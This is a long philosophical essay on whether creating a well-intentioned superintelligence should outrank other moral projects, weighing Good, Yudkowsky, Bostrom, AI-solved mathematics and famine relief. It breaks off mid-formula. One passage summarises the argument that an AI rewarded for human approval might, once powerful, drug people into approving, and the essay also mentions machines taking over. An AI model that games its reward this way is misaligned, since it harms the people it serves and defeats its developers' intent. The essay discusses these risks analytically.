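# Whether Building a Well-Intentioned Advanced AI Should Come Before Other Moral Projects

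## What it means to rank one project above others

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that creating an advanced AI with good intentions matters more than almost anything else people could do, and should come before most other good causes and people's efforts to improve themselves. This is a claim about moral priority, the rank a project holds when it competes with others for effort, money or attention. Versions of the claim go back to the 1960s, and its defenders have changed their minds about it.

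A well-intentioned advanced AI is a highly capable AI system whose own goals favour the good of others, whether or not it achieves them. A machine that only follows orders does not qualify, even if the orders are kind. Most writers who argue that building a well-intentioned advanced AI should come before other moral projects have in mind a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

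Self-cultivation, one of the projects that compete for people's time, is deliberate work on one's own character, understanding and abilities. It is central to Confucian and Aristotelian ethics, among other traditions. Personal ends are the projects, relationships and commitments around which a person organizes her life, such as raising a child or finishing a symphony. She can have a reason to continue with them without thinking they are the most valuable things in the world.

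No AI system had met the definition of superintelligence by December 2026, but systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), an overview of a book on the dangers of AI, had already described systems that drafted legal briefs, solved advanced mathematical problems and diagnosed medical conditions at expert level. AI companies are racing to build more capable systems, so what should come first is now a practical question.

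### Four meanings of "higher priority"

Someone who ranks one project above another may mean that it has greater total value, that additional effort would do more good there, that no amount of the other project's good could outweigh it, or that each person has a duty to work on it. An argument for one of these claims rarely establishes the others.

Suppose a town runs a hospital and a school and has a million pounds to spare. Suppose also that the council can measure the good each does on a single scale, which is a large assumption but a convenient one. On its present budget, the hospital does 100 units of good a year and the school does 60. An extra million would add 1 unit at the hospital, where it would buy a scanner that stands idle most days, and 5 at the school, where the roof leaks and two classrooms are shut.

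If the town could keep only the hospital or the school, it should keep the hospital, which has the greater total value. But the town is deciding where to spend another million pounds, which would do five times as much good at the school. The school therefore has marginal priority, meaning that the next unit of effort should go there, given what people are already doing. Let H(x) be the good the hospital does on a budget of x, and S(y) the good the school does on a budget of y. Then H(x) > S(y), but H′(x) < S′(y), where the prime marks the rate at which the good grows as the budget grows. Such cases are common and tend to arise whenever a well-funded project has already bought the things that matter most to it.

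Lexical priority is priority that no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh. The name comes from the dictionary, where every word beginning with A precedes every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. A council that gave health lexical priority would buy the scanner for its 1 unit of good even if the same money could do 5,000 units of good at the school. The school would get its roof only when more spending could no longer improve anyone's health, which would never happen. Few people would run a town this way, but saying that a cause "comes before everything" can suggest this kind of priority.

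Even if the hospital ranks first on every count so far, that alone does not oblige the baker to retrain as a nurse. She may have no gift for nursing, ten better candidates may have applied, and perhaps she owes the hospital only her taxes. The mathematics teacher signed a contract in June, so she owes her work to the school this year however high the hospital ranks. Deciding what a town should put first does not settle what any one resident must do, which depends on facts about that resident.

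The same divergences can arise with advanced AI. An invention on which human survival depended would have greater total value than nearly anything else. Yet if several companies are already racing to build it, one more engineer may add very little, and the next donation might do more good against malaria. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom has done the most to put the case in terms of expected value, which is value weighted by probability. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he argued that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk are worth an enormous amount. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because his argument concerns small changes, it is closer to a claim about marginal priority than a statement of the total stakes would be. But it does not establish how much the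 next million pounds or the next researcher would reduce the risk, and without that estimate nobody can compare the work with malaria nets. Enormous value is also not the same as lexical priority, since enough of some other good could in principle exceed it. In practice, however, the value may be so large that it settles every comparison as a lexical rule would.

### Building sooner, building well, and waiting

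The project also needs defining, because people who say it is important to create a good AI often conflate three goals: building such an AI sooner, making sure that any AI anyone builds is well-intentioned, and delaying construction until the builders know how to make it so.

Speeding up AI, delaying it, and working on its intentions have different measures of success. Someone who favors speed sees every year saved as a gain, while an advocate of delay sees it as a loss because it leaves less time to learn how to do the job properly. Someone who works on the AI's intentions may not mind much about the date, since a sound method for giving an AI good goals is useful whether construction takes five years or fifty. Speed and delay therefore conflict directly, while work on intentions is compatible with either. A donor who hears that "good AI" is the top priority and gives money to a company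 that builds AI faster may be working against the person who persuaded her.

If great intelligence brought good morals with it, anyone who built a superintelligence would have built a well-intentioned one, and the distinction between the two projects would be pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in an autobiographical essay on the site Read the Sequences that when he was young it seemed obvious to him that superintelligence must imply "supermorality". Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, granted that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, but he left it to the designers to specify what would motivate it. A machine may understand what would be good for people without wanting to bring it about.

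### How the claim began, and how its authors changed their minds

In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one. This would set off an "explosion", after which machines would handle all the problems of science and technology. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

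Six years later he stressed speed. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He meant a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Docility is a weaker requirement than the one he had set in 1959, since a docile machine may not care about anyone.

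Good also estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested, half in jest, that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, and doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On those figures, the investment breaks even if the chance of success is one in a billion. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", so the calculation must also include possible losses. Let p be the chance that the money leads to a gain of a megakeynes and q the chance that it leads to a loss of the same size. The investment is then worthwhile only if p − q is greater than one in a billion. That threshold is so small that the decision depends almost entirely on whether p is larger than q. Money spent purely on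 speed may raise both, while work on the machine's intentions is meant to raise p and lower q. Delay makes sense if q is larger for now.

Good seems to have come to think that it was. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, to accompany an award from a computing society. After Good's death, the documentary maker James Barrat obtained a copy from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and he quotes the relevant lines in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good "now suspects" that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings. The evidence is thin, since the note was playful and nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat was writing his own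 book about the dangers of AI. Still, Barrat quotes Good directly, and the lines are consistent with the doubts Good had voiced in 1959 and 1965.

By the time Good wrote that note, a younger generation had taken up the hope he was abandoning. Its most ardent statement is Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). By "the Singularity" Yudkowsky meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and by a Singularitarian someone who thinks this desirable and works to bring it about. Every day, he wrote, 150,000 people die, and most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He thought a superintelligence might end death, poverty, cruelty and tyranny together and let every human being go on growing without limit, though he said this could never be promised. Because he was working to stop all of this suffering, he felt able to look any abused child or starving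 beggar in the eye, and he lived free of the background guilt that, in a phrase he adapted from Douglas Adams, comes with being alive in Western civilisation. There is no reason to doubt that he felt this way, but he did not supply the further argument needed to show that effort on one uncertain project settles what a person owes to people who are starving now.

Yudkowsky did argue for speed. He reasoned that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. In his view, delay would leave humanity with the same options while many living people died of old age; all four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He also thought a long delay would require coercion, which would push the technology into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists. He concluded that humanity's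 best chance was to create the Singularity "as fast as possible". He opposed banning even nanotechnology, although he expected the technology to cause a very short, planet-wide war.

A thought experiment shows how far Yudkowsky ranked speed above good intentions at this stage. Suppose we knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including its makers. He thought that creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age. But he did not tell everyone to join in. The Singularity was to be each adherent's personal goal, and a person could pursue it for selfish reasons if she was willing to share everyone else's fate. The manifesto therefore makes a very strong claim about total value but contains almost nothing about duty.

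Yudkowsky stopped pushing ahead at full speed in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He had argued carefully for going ahead without full knowledge, and he now saw that even the best available argument can get everybody killed. He thought that someone as ignorant as he had been could only have been saved by refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe. Some people worry that careless rivals would get there first, and he replied that being beaten feels more real to them than the prospect of making the fatal mistake themselves.

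One reader commented under the essay that working out how to make an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who did the friendliness work first would finish second. Another replied that finishing sooner is worth nothing unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both may well be right, and together their points are a reason to slow everyone down at once. On his website, Yudkowsky now describes everything he dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which includes the *Principles*.

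Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the language of priority to a much wider public. In its last sentence, he describes "our principal moral priority" as reducing existential risk and reaching a path for civilisation that leads to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment", meaning the resources of the wider universe. Readers sometimes take him to mean building a superintelligence. He does argue elsewhere that a superintelligence could help people handle other dangerous technologies if it came before them, but the sentence does not call for haste. He also says the ranking holds "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", a qualification that people who quote him tend to omit. An impersonal view judges outcomes by all the good they contain, including the lives of people who may never be born. Someone who cares mainly about people who exist or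 will exist anyway could accept everything else in the book and reject the ranking.

Yudkowsky later shifted from arguing that advanced AI should be built well to arguing that it should not be built. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that developers using present methods will almost certainly fail to give a superhuman AI the goals they intend. They compare this to evolution, according to a summary in AI Frontiers. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness, but their more capable descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, developers who reward an AI when people express approval may end up with a system that, once powerful enough, drugs people into expressing it. Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with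 Annotations*, proposes barring state parties from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone within their borders to do so.

MIRI's governance researchers worked out a version in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. The time gained would go partly to research on how to design superhuman minds safely, so the researchers have not given up on a good AI and want the delay to help achieve it.

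Yudkowsky's 2000 argument against delay still applies, however. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 1.1 billion people would die during a twenty-year pause. How heavily those deaths count against a ban depends on how many of those people an early superintelligence would have saved, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would kill them instead.

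## The claim that advanced AI would advance every other project

Someone who has given her working life to Alzheimer's disease may hear that she would do more for her patients by helping to create an AI that could cure it. Whoever tells her this accepts that her cause matters and recommends a different route to the same end. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A lack of knowledge or skill holds back most worthwhile projects.
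2. A superintelligence would supply both.
3. If it were well-intentioned, it would use them for us.
4. So effort spent on creating it serves the other projects better than direct effort does.

In 2003 Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and gave disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds as examples. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that an AI smarter than humans could also help to avert nuclear dangers and let people live more meaningful lives. Part of the argument's appeal is that it requires little moral agreement. An Alzheimer's researcher can accept it without caring about the far future or about people who may never be born, as long as she is willing to pursue her existing goal indirectly.

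### What holds projects back

The argument fits Alzheimer's disease, which nobody knows how to stop, better than it fits malaria. Health workers have known for decades that treated bed nets prevent infections, but many families lack them because nobody has paid for or delivered them. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft book chapter, makes a similar point about climate change and poverty, which seem intractable partly because solving them takes massive coordination among parties who habitually act in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and such a solution may not exist.

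One reply is that coordination is partly a skill. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, and a good enough negotiator might draft a climate treaty that every government would sign. A more convincing reply is that new technology can remove the need to coordinate. If clean power costs less than coal everywhere, a government can act selfishly and still cut its emissions. If someone invents a malaria vaccine that costs pennies and needs no refrigeration, a district clinic can buy it without waiting for a donor. Money and political agreement often run short because the known solutions are expensive, and better knowledge can make them cheap. But some projects conflict. If one campaign wants a country to permit assisted dying and another wants the country to forbid it, no discovery will advance both. Ignorance plausibly holds back most projects, but a superintelligence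 could not advance all of them.

A superintelligence would, almost by definition, supply the missing knowledge, but some knowledge comes only from observing what happens. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an essay from late 2026, points out that physics ultimately relies on experiment to choose between theories that are all viable on paper. Similarly, in medicine, learning whether a drug protects people for ten years requires giving it to them and waiting ten years. Regulators, hospitals and parliaments then add further delays.

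A cleverer researcher can still reduce the number of trials, even if she cannot shorten any of them. If finding a treatment by present methods takes twenty trials of five years each, run one after another because the first nineteen candidates fail, the search takes a century. A superintelligence that chose its candidates well enough to need only two trials would finish in ten years, which is still too late for a patient who has three years to live.

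The third premise, that a well-intentioned superintelligence would use its abilities for us, does not follow from the definition, because an AI can favour the good of others and fail to bring it about. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to follow instructions. Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that people could get round this by asking the machine to estimate what they would conclude if they deliberated for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. That might well help, but they would have to decide whether to trust an estimate they could not check. Bostrom also worried that the builders might make the machine serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He thought that if the benefits were vast enough, their exact division would matter less than making sure everybody got a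 significant share.

Whether anyone can give an AI good character is a separate question. Even if someone can, and the other premises are true, it does not follow that building the AI should come before other moral projects. That conclusion also requires that an Alzheimer's researcher's move into AI would affect when the AI arrives or how good it is, and that her patients can wait. Bostrom's best-known advice about waiting was for people working on questions that had already been open for centuries.

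### Philosophy with a deadline

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important and didn't. Bostrom calls the remark harsh but thinks it hints at a truth. On his account, a discovery makes information available sooner than it would otherwise have been. The discovery's value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself.

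Suppose a theorem is worth 10 units of good a year once someone proves it, and a machine will eventually prove it if no person does. A mathematician who proves it 30 years before the machine would contributes 30 × 10 = 300 units. If she is only 2 years ahead, the same proof contributes 20 units. If she could instead spend the effort on something else worth 100 units, proving the theorem does more good only if her lead is more than 10 years. She does not know when the machine would prove the theorem, so she has to use her expected lead. If leads of 30 years and 2 years are equally likely, her expected lead is 16 years, and proving the theorem is the better choice, with an expected contribution of 160 units.

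Bostrom thought that a superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced humans, would answer fundamental questions in science and philosophy better than today's thinkers. He therefore suggested postponing work on "some of the eternal questions for a little while" and using the time to raise the chance that humanity will have competent successors to answer them. In a footnote, he added that he did not want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy, and that he thought it probably very good that some people can follow their curiosity wherever it leads. He suggested only that "at the margin" some of the best minds might want to move to problems where a slightly earlier answer makes a difference.

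The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quoted these passages at length and found them wise and balanced, but he noticed something odd about how they value discoveries. Two teams had announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day, and Häggström asked readers to assume that nobody else would have proved it for another ten years. If either team had not worked on it, the other would still have produced the proof. By this accounting, each team's work was worth nothing, even though together they brought the proof forward by a decade.

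The oddity that the second team's effort looks worthless in hindsight mostly disappears if one values the work before anyone knows who will succeed. If each team has an independent 50 percent chance of producing the proof, two teams have a 75 percent chance between them, so the second team adds 25 percentage points. At 10 units a year, a ten-year lead is worth 100 units, and the second team's effort is worth 25.

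A reader named Bo raised a harder difficulty in the comments. Mathematical results become useful in combination with other things, often long after they are found, and nobody can predict when. Google's method of ranking web pages drew on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was already many decades old. Bo thought that finding the theorem fifty years later would have made no difference to Google, but that finding it two hundred years later would have. In the example above, if the mathematician is 30 years ahead of the machine but nobody uses the theorem for the first 25, her lead is worth only 5 years, or 50 units. Häggström answered that researchers always have to choose their problems under uncertainty and do the best they can. That is fair, but the uncertainty will make the figures in any real case very rough.

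Bo also thought that the valuable step in such cases was asking an interesting question. A really helpful AI would therefore need to respond to the request "find something new and interesting". Proving the Riemann hypothesis on command would not include that step. He doubted that AI would be much help with new questions any time soon.

### The mathematics of 2026

Twelve years later, an AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 and said that Claude, the company's model, had far outpaced him near the end. The communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

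In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of 4,000 it had posed to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of these results were full solutions, and put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote that AI had become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems, and that this had no precedent in the history of science.

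These results strengthen the case that AI can supply missing knowledge. In 2025, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* found no good reason to assume that fluency with language would lead to scientific creativity. Systems built on language models, though not yet superintelligent, now solve mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The results also show how quickly a mathematician's lead can shrink. If a machine would have proved a theorem in 2026, someone who proved it in 2014 contributed 120 units on the scale used above, and someone who proved it in 2024 contributed 20. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist in Edinburgh, was working on the Boone–Higman conjecture when OpenAI's release settled it. According to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk* (2026), the release probably contained solutions to eight of the ten main problems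 he had dreamed of solving in his career. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers twice saw a model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

This would have been hard to plan for. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. A mathematician who expected to finish her own proof in 2030 could have counted on a lead of five years, or 50 units, but would have ended up with none. However, OpenAI's model got results on only about 9 percent of the problems it was given. Someone working on one of the other 3,628 may still have a long lead, but she has little way of knowing whether she does.

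A simple count of years leaves out some of the value of earlier human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. If mathematicians had all taken a long break in 2014, the models would have had less to build on. Bostrom can accept this, since he allowed that an early result is valuable when it serves as a foundation for further work that is itself important and urgent. But Sauer did not know that AI models would build on his work, and it is difficult to see how he could have.

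It is also unclear when a theorem starts to yield its 10 units a year. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. He has no doubt that mathematicians would find uses for the new ideas once they understood them, but he adds that people might also leave the understanding to the machines. The Fields medallist James Maynard told reporters that he was "super excited" about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. In September 2026, after an earlier OpenAI proof, 28 Fields medallists had warned in an open letter that using open problems as tests for new models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues added their names, according to Hindustan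 Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). If understanding is what people want from mathematics, the machine's date in Bostrom's calculation should be when someone understands its proof. For some results that could be years after the proof, which would lengthen the human mathematician's lead.

None of this tests the second half of Bostrom's advice, to spend the time saved on making sure that our successors are competent. At least one mathematician has now followed that advice. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the prize-winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was trying to direct people into AI safety as much as he could. The value of his career change depends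 on how much he can do for safety at a company that is also racing to build advanced AI, which nobody yet knows.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a proof within days, and the proof needs no volunteers, licence or parliamentary majority. Yudkowsky thought the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything one can definitely test. That would include a good deal of engineering and software, but much less of the work of reducing corruption in a country.

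### Goods that nobody else can supply

After computers overtook the best human players of Go, people went on playing professionally, because the game is a contest between people. djbinder contrasts this with mathematics, which is cumulative, since a theorem stays proved no matter who or what proved it. An AI can therefore complete a mathematician's project in a way that it cannot complete a Go player's. Many of the things people care about, perhaps including self-cultivation, are more like Go. A father who wants to teach his daughter to swim does not get what he wants if a machine teaches her, however well she swims afterwards.

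Some mathematicians say the same of their own subject. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, the maths editor of *Quanta Magazine*, describes open problems as "interesting journeys" on which people discover tools and ask new questions, and complains that AI models "just skip to the end". Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes as his motto the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

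Häggström had considered and rejected this objection in 2014. He thought it arbitrary and "more than a little anthropochauvinistic" to say that a discovery loses its value if an enhanced human or an AI makes it. He admitted that he got no thrill from games between chess programs. But he argued that very few people can appreciate a great proof, and nearly all of them are mathematicians, so an argument based on such thrills comes close to asking taxpayers to pay for mathematicians' enjoyment. A reader replied that humanity's task is not to lengthen a list of proven truths. Häggström agreed, but asked why unenhanced humans had to do the rest of the work as well.

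Häggström is probably right about public funding, but he has not shown that the work is worthless to the people who do it. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, expects that AI will change how people study mathematics but that the joy of studying it will remain. A defender of the indirect argument can agree and reply that AI would still help, since it could keep the swimming father healthy and give him more free afternoons. That would benefit him, but it gives him no reason to postpone the lessons, because his daughter will be seven for only one year. Delegation makes sense for projects whose value lies in a result, and many projects in ordinary life are not of that kind.

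### Which dangerous technology should come first

The order in which dangerous technologies arrive can matter more than the date. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. He compared it with advanced nanotechnology, the precise building of things from molecules, which people might use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, it could help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, people must face its dangers without that help and then, if they survive, the dangers of superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

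Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent from nanotechnology and 20 percent from superintelligence, and that a superintelligence which turns out well eliminates the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 80 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. On these assumptions, superintelligence should come first even though it is more dangerous.

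The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it comes. But people might use the extra years to learn how to build it safely, so the care and haste that Bostrom asked for can conflict. If waiting cut its risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would be 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, and waiting would be safer. On these numbers, waiting is safer whenever it brings the risk from superintelligence below about 11 percent.

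It also assumes that superintelligence is more or less inevitable. Let q be the chance that nobody ever builds it if people put it off now. The chance of surviving with nanotechnology first is then 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2q), which exceeds 80 percent once q is above about 44 percent. Few people would put q that high, and anyone who did would also have to count the benefits humanity would lose without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought in 2010 that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would tempt countries to break it. MIRI's researchers drafted an agreement in 2025 to try to show that enforcement is possible. But it aims at a delay of decades, and a long delay can make the technology safer without making q large.

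If superintelligence is inevitable, it is harder to argue that people should help build it. One more engineer does not determine whether it exists, and on Bostrom's own account of discovery, her contribution is worth only the benefit of having it slightly earlier. If her employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, her contribution may be worth nothing. The usual reply is that a small part of a huge benefit can still be large. If a good superintelligence would produce a million units of good a year for a thousand years, an engineer who brings it forward by one day adds about 2,700 units, far more than the mathematician added with her 30-year lead.

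But by bringing the machine a day sooner, she also gives people working on safety one day less. The thousand years are worth a billion units, so if losing that day raises the chance of failure by three in a million, the expected loss is 3,000 units, which cancels the gain. Because earlier arrival is a temporary benefit and the machine's goals affect everything afterwards, an engineer who makes those goals even slightly more likely to be good may do much more good than one who makes the machine arrive early. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly recommended starting with work whose benefits compound over time, such as research on designs whose goals stay stable as the AI improves itself. If superintelligence is inevitable, that is a reason to focus on building it well rather than sooner.

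### The count, the nun and the Moon

People defended expensive technology as an indirect way of helping the poor long before anyone made that argument about AI. In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun who worked in Zambia, wrote to Ernst Stuhlinger, a senior scientist at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center who was working on plans for a voyage to Mars. She asked how he could propose spending billions of dollars on the voyage while so many children were starving. Stuhlinger replied at length in *Why Explore Space?* (1970), which NASA later published.

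Stuhlinger told her about a kind count who lived in a small German town about 400 years earlier and gave much of his income to the poor. The count met a man who laboured by day so that he could spend a few hours each evening grinding small lenses, which he mounted in tubes to look at tiny objects. The count invited him to the castle and paid him to work on his lenses full time. The plague-stricken townspeople complained that the count was spending money on a useless hobby. He answered that he would give them as much as he could afford, but would also support the lens-maker because something would come of the work one day. Work of this kind led to the microscope, which did a great deal to rid most of the world of plague. Stuhlinger concluded that the count had relieved far more suffering by funding the lens-maker than he would have by giving the town all the money he could spare.

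The story shows that research with no obvious use can do more good than charity, but it is less useful as a precedent for ranking one project above all others. The count kept giving to the poor while he paid for the lenses. Stuhlinger's request was equally modest, since he pointed out that the space programme took only 1.6 percent of the national budget. He also chose his example knowing how it ended. Other counts paid for alchemists, and those cases are not cited in defence of research. The people who complained about the lens-maker were also right that he would do nothing for them, because scientists did not identify the plague bacterium until 1894, about three hundred years after the count's death.

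Apollo's critics had made the townspeople's complaint in person the year before. The programme cost $25 billion in 1960s money, according to Space.com's *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch*. On the eve of the launch in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led demonstrators with mule-drawn carts to the Kennedy Space Center. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, he was protesting against what he called America's "distorted sense of national priorities". Eric Niiler writes for History.com that Abernathy said he was "profoundly moved" by the achievement, but demanded that the country do as much for starving people as it did for space. Abernathy also asked NASA to put its technical staff to work on hunger.

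The head of NASA, Thomas Paine, came out to meet the demonstrators. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he told Abernathy that if the country could solve poverty by "not pushing the button" the next day, NASA would not push it. Paine was right that cancelling the launch would not solve poverty, because NASA had already spent the money and cancelling would have fed hardly anyone. But he missed the demonstrators' point, since they objected to the decisions that had produced the rocket and to the next ones. Another of their leaders, Hosea Williams, said that they did not oppose the Moon shot but were protesting the country's failure to choose human priorities. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Civil Rights Activists Protest Apollo 11* (2019), the historian Roger Launius calls the critics' question very valid and says that NASA struggled throughout its history to answer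 it, without much success.

The same question faces anyone who would move money from famine relief to AI. A child who starves this year gains nothing from a superintelligence that ends hunger in 2040, and nobody can compensate her later. A defender can reply that the children a later cure would save are just as real, so a donor who helps only present children also leaves others to die. That is correct, and the number of lives on each side matters. But it doesn't support the idea that the present child's claim can wait. Bostrom advised postponing eternal questions, which are eternal partly because nothing terrible happens if the answer is late, whereas people die when famine relief is late. To justify taking money from famine relief, the indirect argument has to show that the expected gain is large enough to outweigh the deaths the money would have prevented, not just that AI will eventually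 deal with hunger.

Relying on advanced AI to solve other problems is worse if the attempt to build it does harm. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* is directed mainly at people who would speed up AI development, despite its heavy use of energy and water, in the hope that superintelligence will solve the climate crisis. It cites a 2024 news report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted to go all in on data centres because the world would not meet its climate goals anyway. The harm is known and comes first, while the benefit depends on a series of assumptions and will almost certainly come too late to help much. The chapter concludes that the risk is unacceptable and that the consequence of the attempt "could be the extinction of humanity".

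That last claim is much too strong on the evidence given. The chapter doesn't estimate how much warming the attempt would add, so nobody can weigh the harm against even a small chance of a very large benefit. Its scepticism about what AI could soon achieve also now looks excessive, at least in mathematics. A gamble can be worth taking even when success is unlikely, and a system well short of superintelligence might find a better battery. The objection about climate applies even to a capable AI, though, because governments already know how to cut emissions faster than they do and might ignore a better plan too. Anyone who counts on AI to repair the damage has to explain why people would act on its plan.

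## How many lives are at stake, and whose

Whether money should move from famine relief to advanced AI depends on how many people each would help, and the number for AI depends on whose lives count. About eight billion people are alive now. *It's Good to Create Happy People*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number who could live in the far future at around 10⁵².

A person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes, the view is appealing partly because no existing person is worse off if we decline to create someone who would have had a good life. On this view, extinction is a disaster because it kills eight billion people, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. On an impersonal view, the missing generations are nearly all of the loss.

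People who disagree about whose lives count have reason to back different projects, rather than to agree that a good AI should come first and differ only over how strongly. Someone who counts only living people should want superintelligence fairly soon, even if it is very dangerous, while someone who counts future people should want it to be much safer first.

### The gamble for people alive today

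Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what a person-affecting view implies about when to launch it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could kill her, though she will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical change everyone now living will die too.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

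Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. A remaining life expectancy of 400 years, rather than 1,400, would still give a threshold of 90 percent.

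The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

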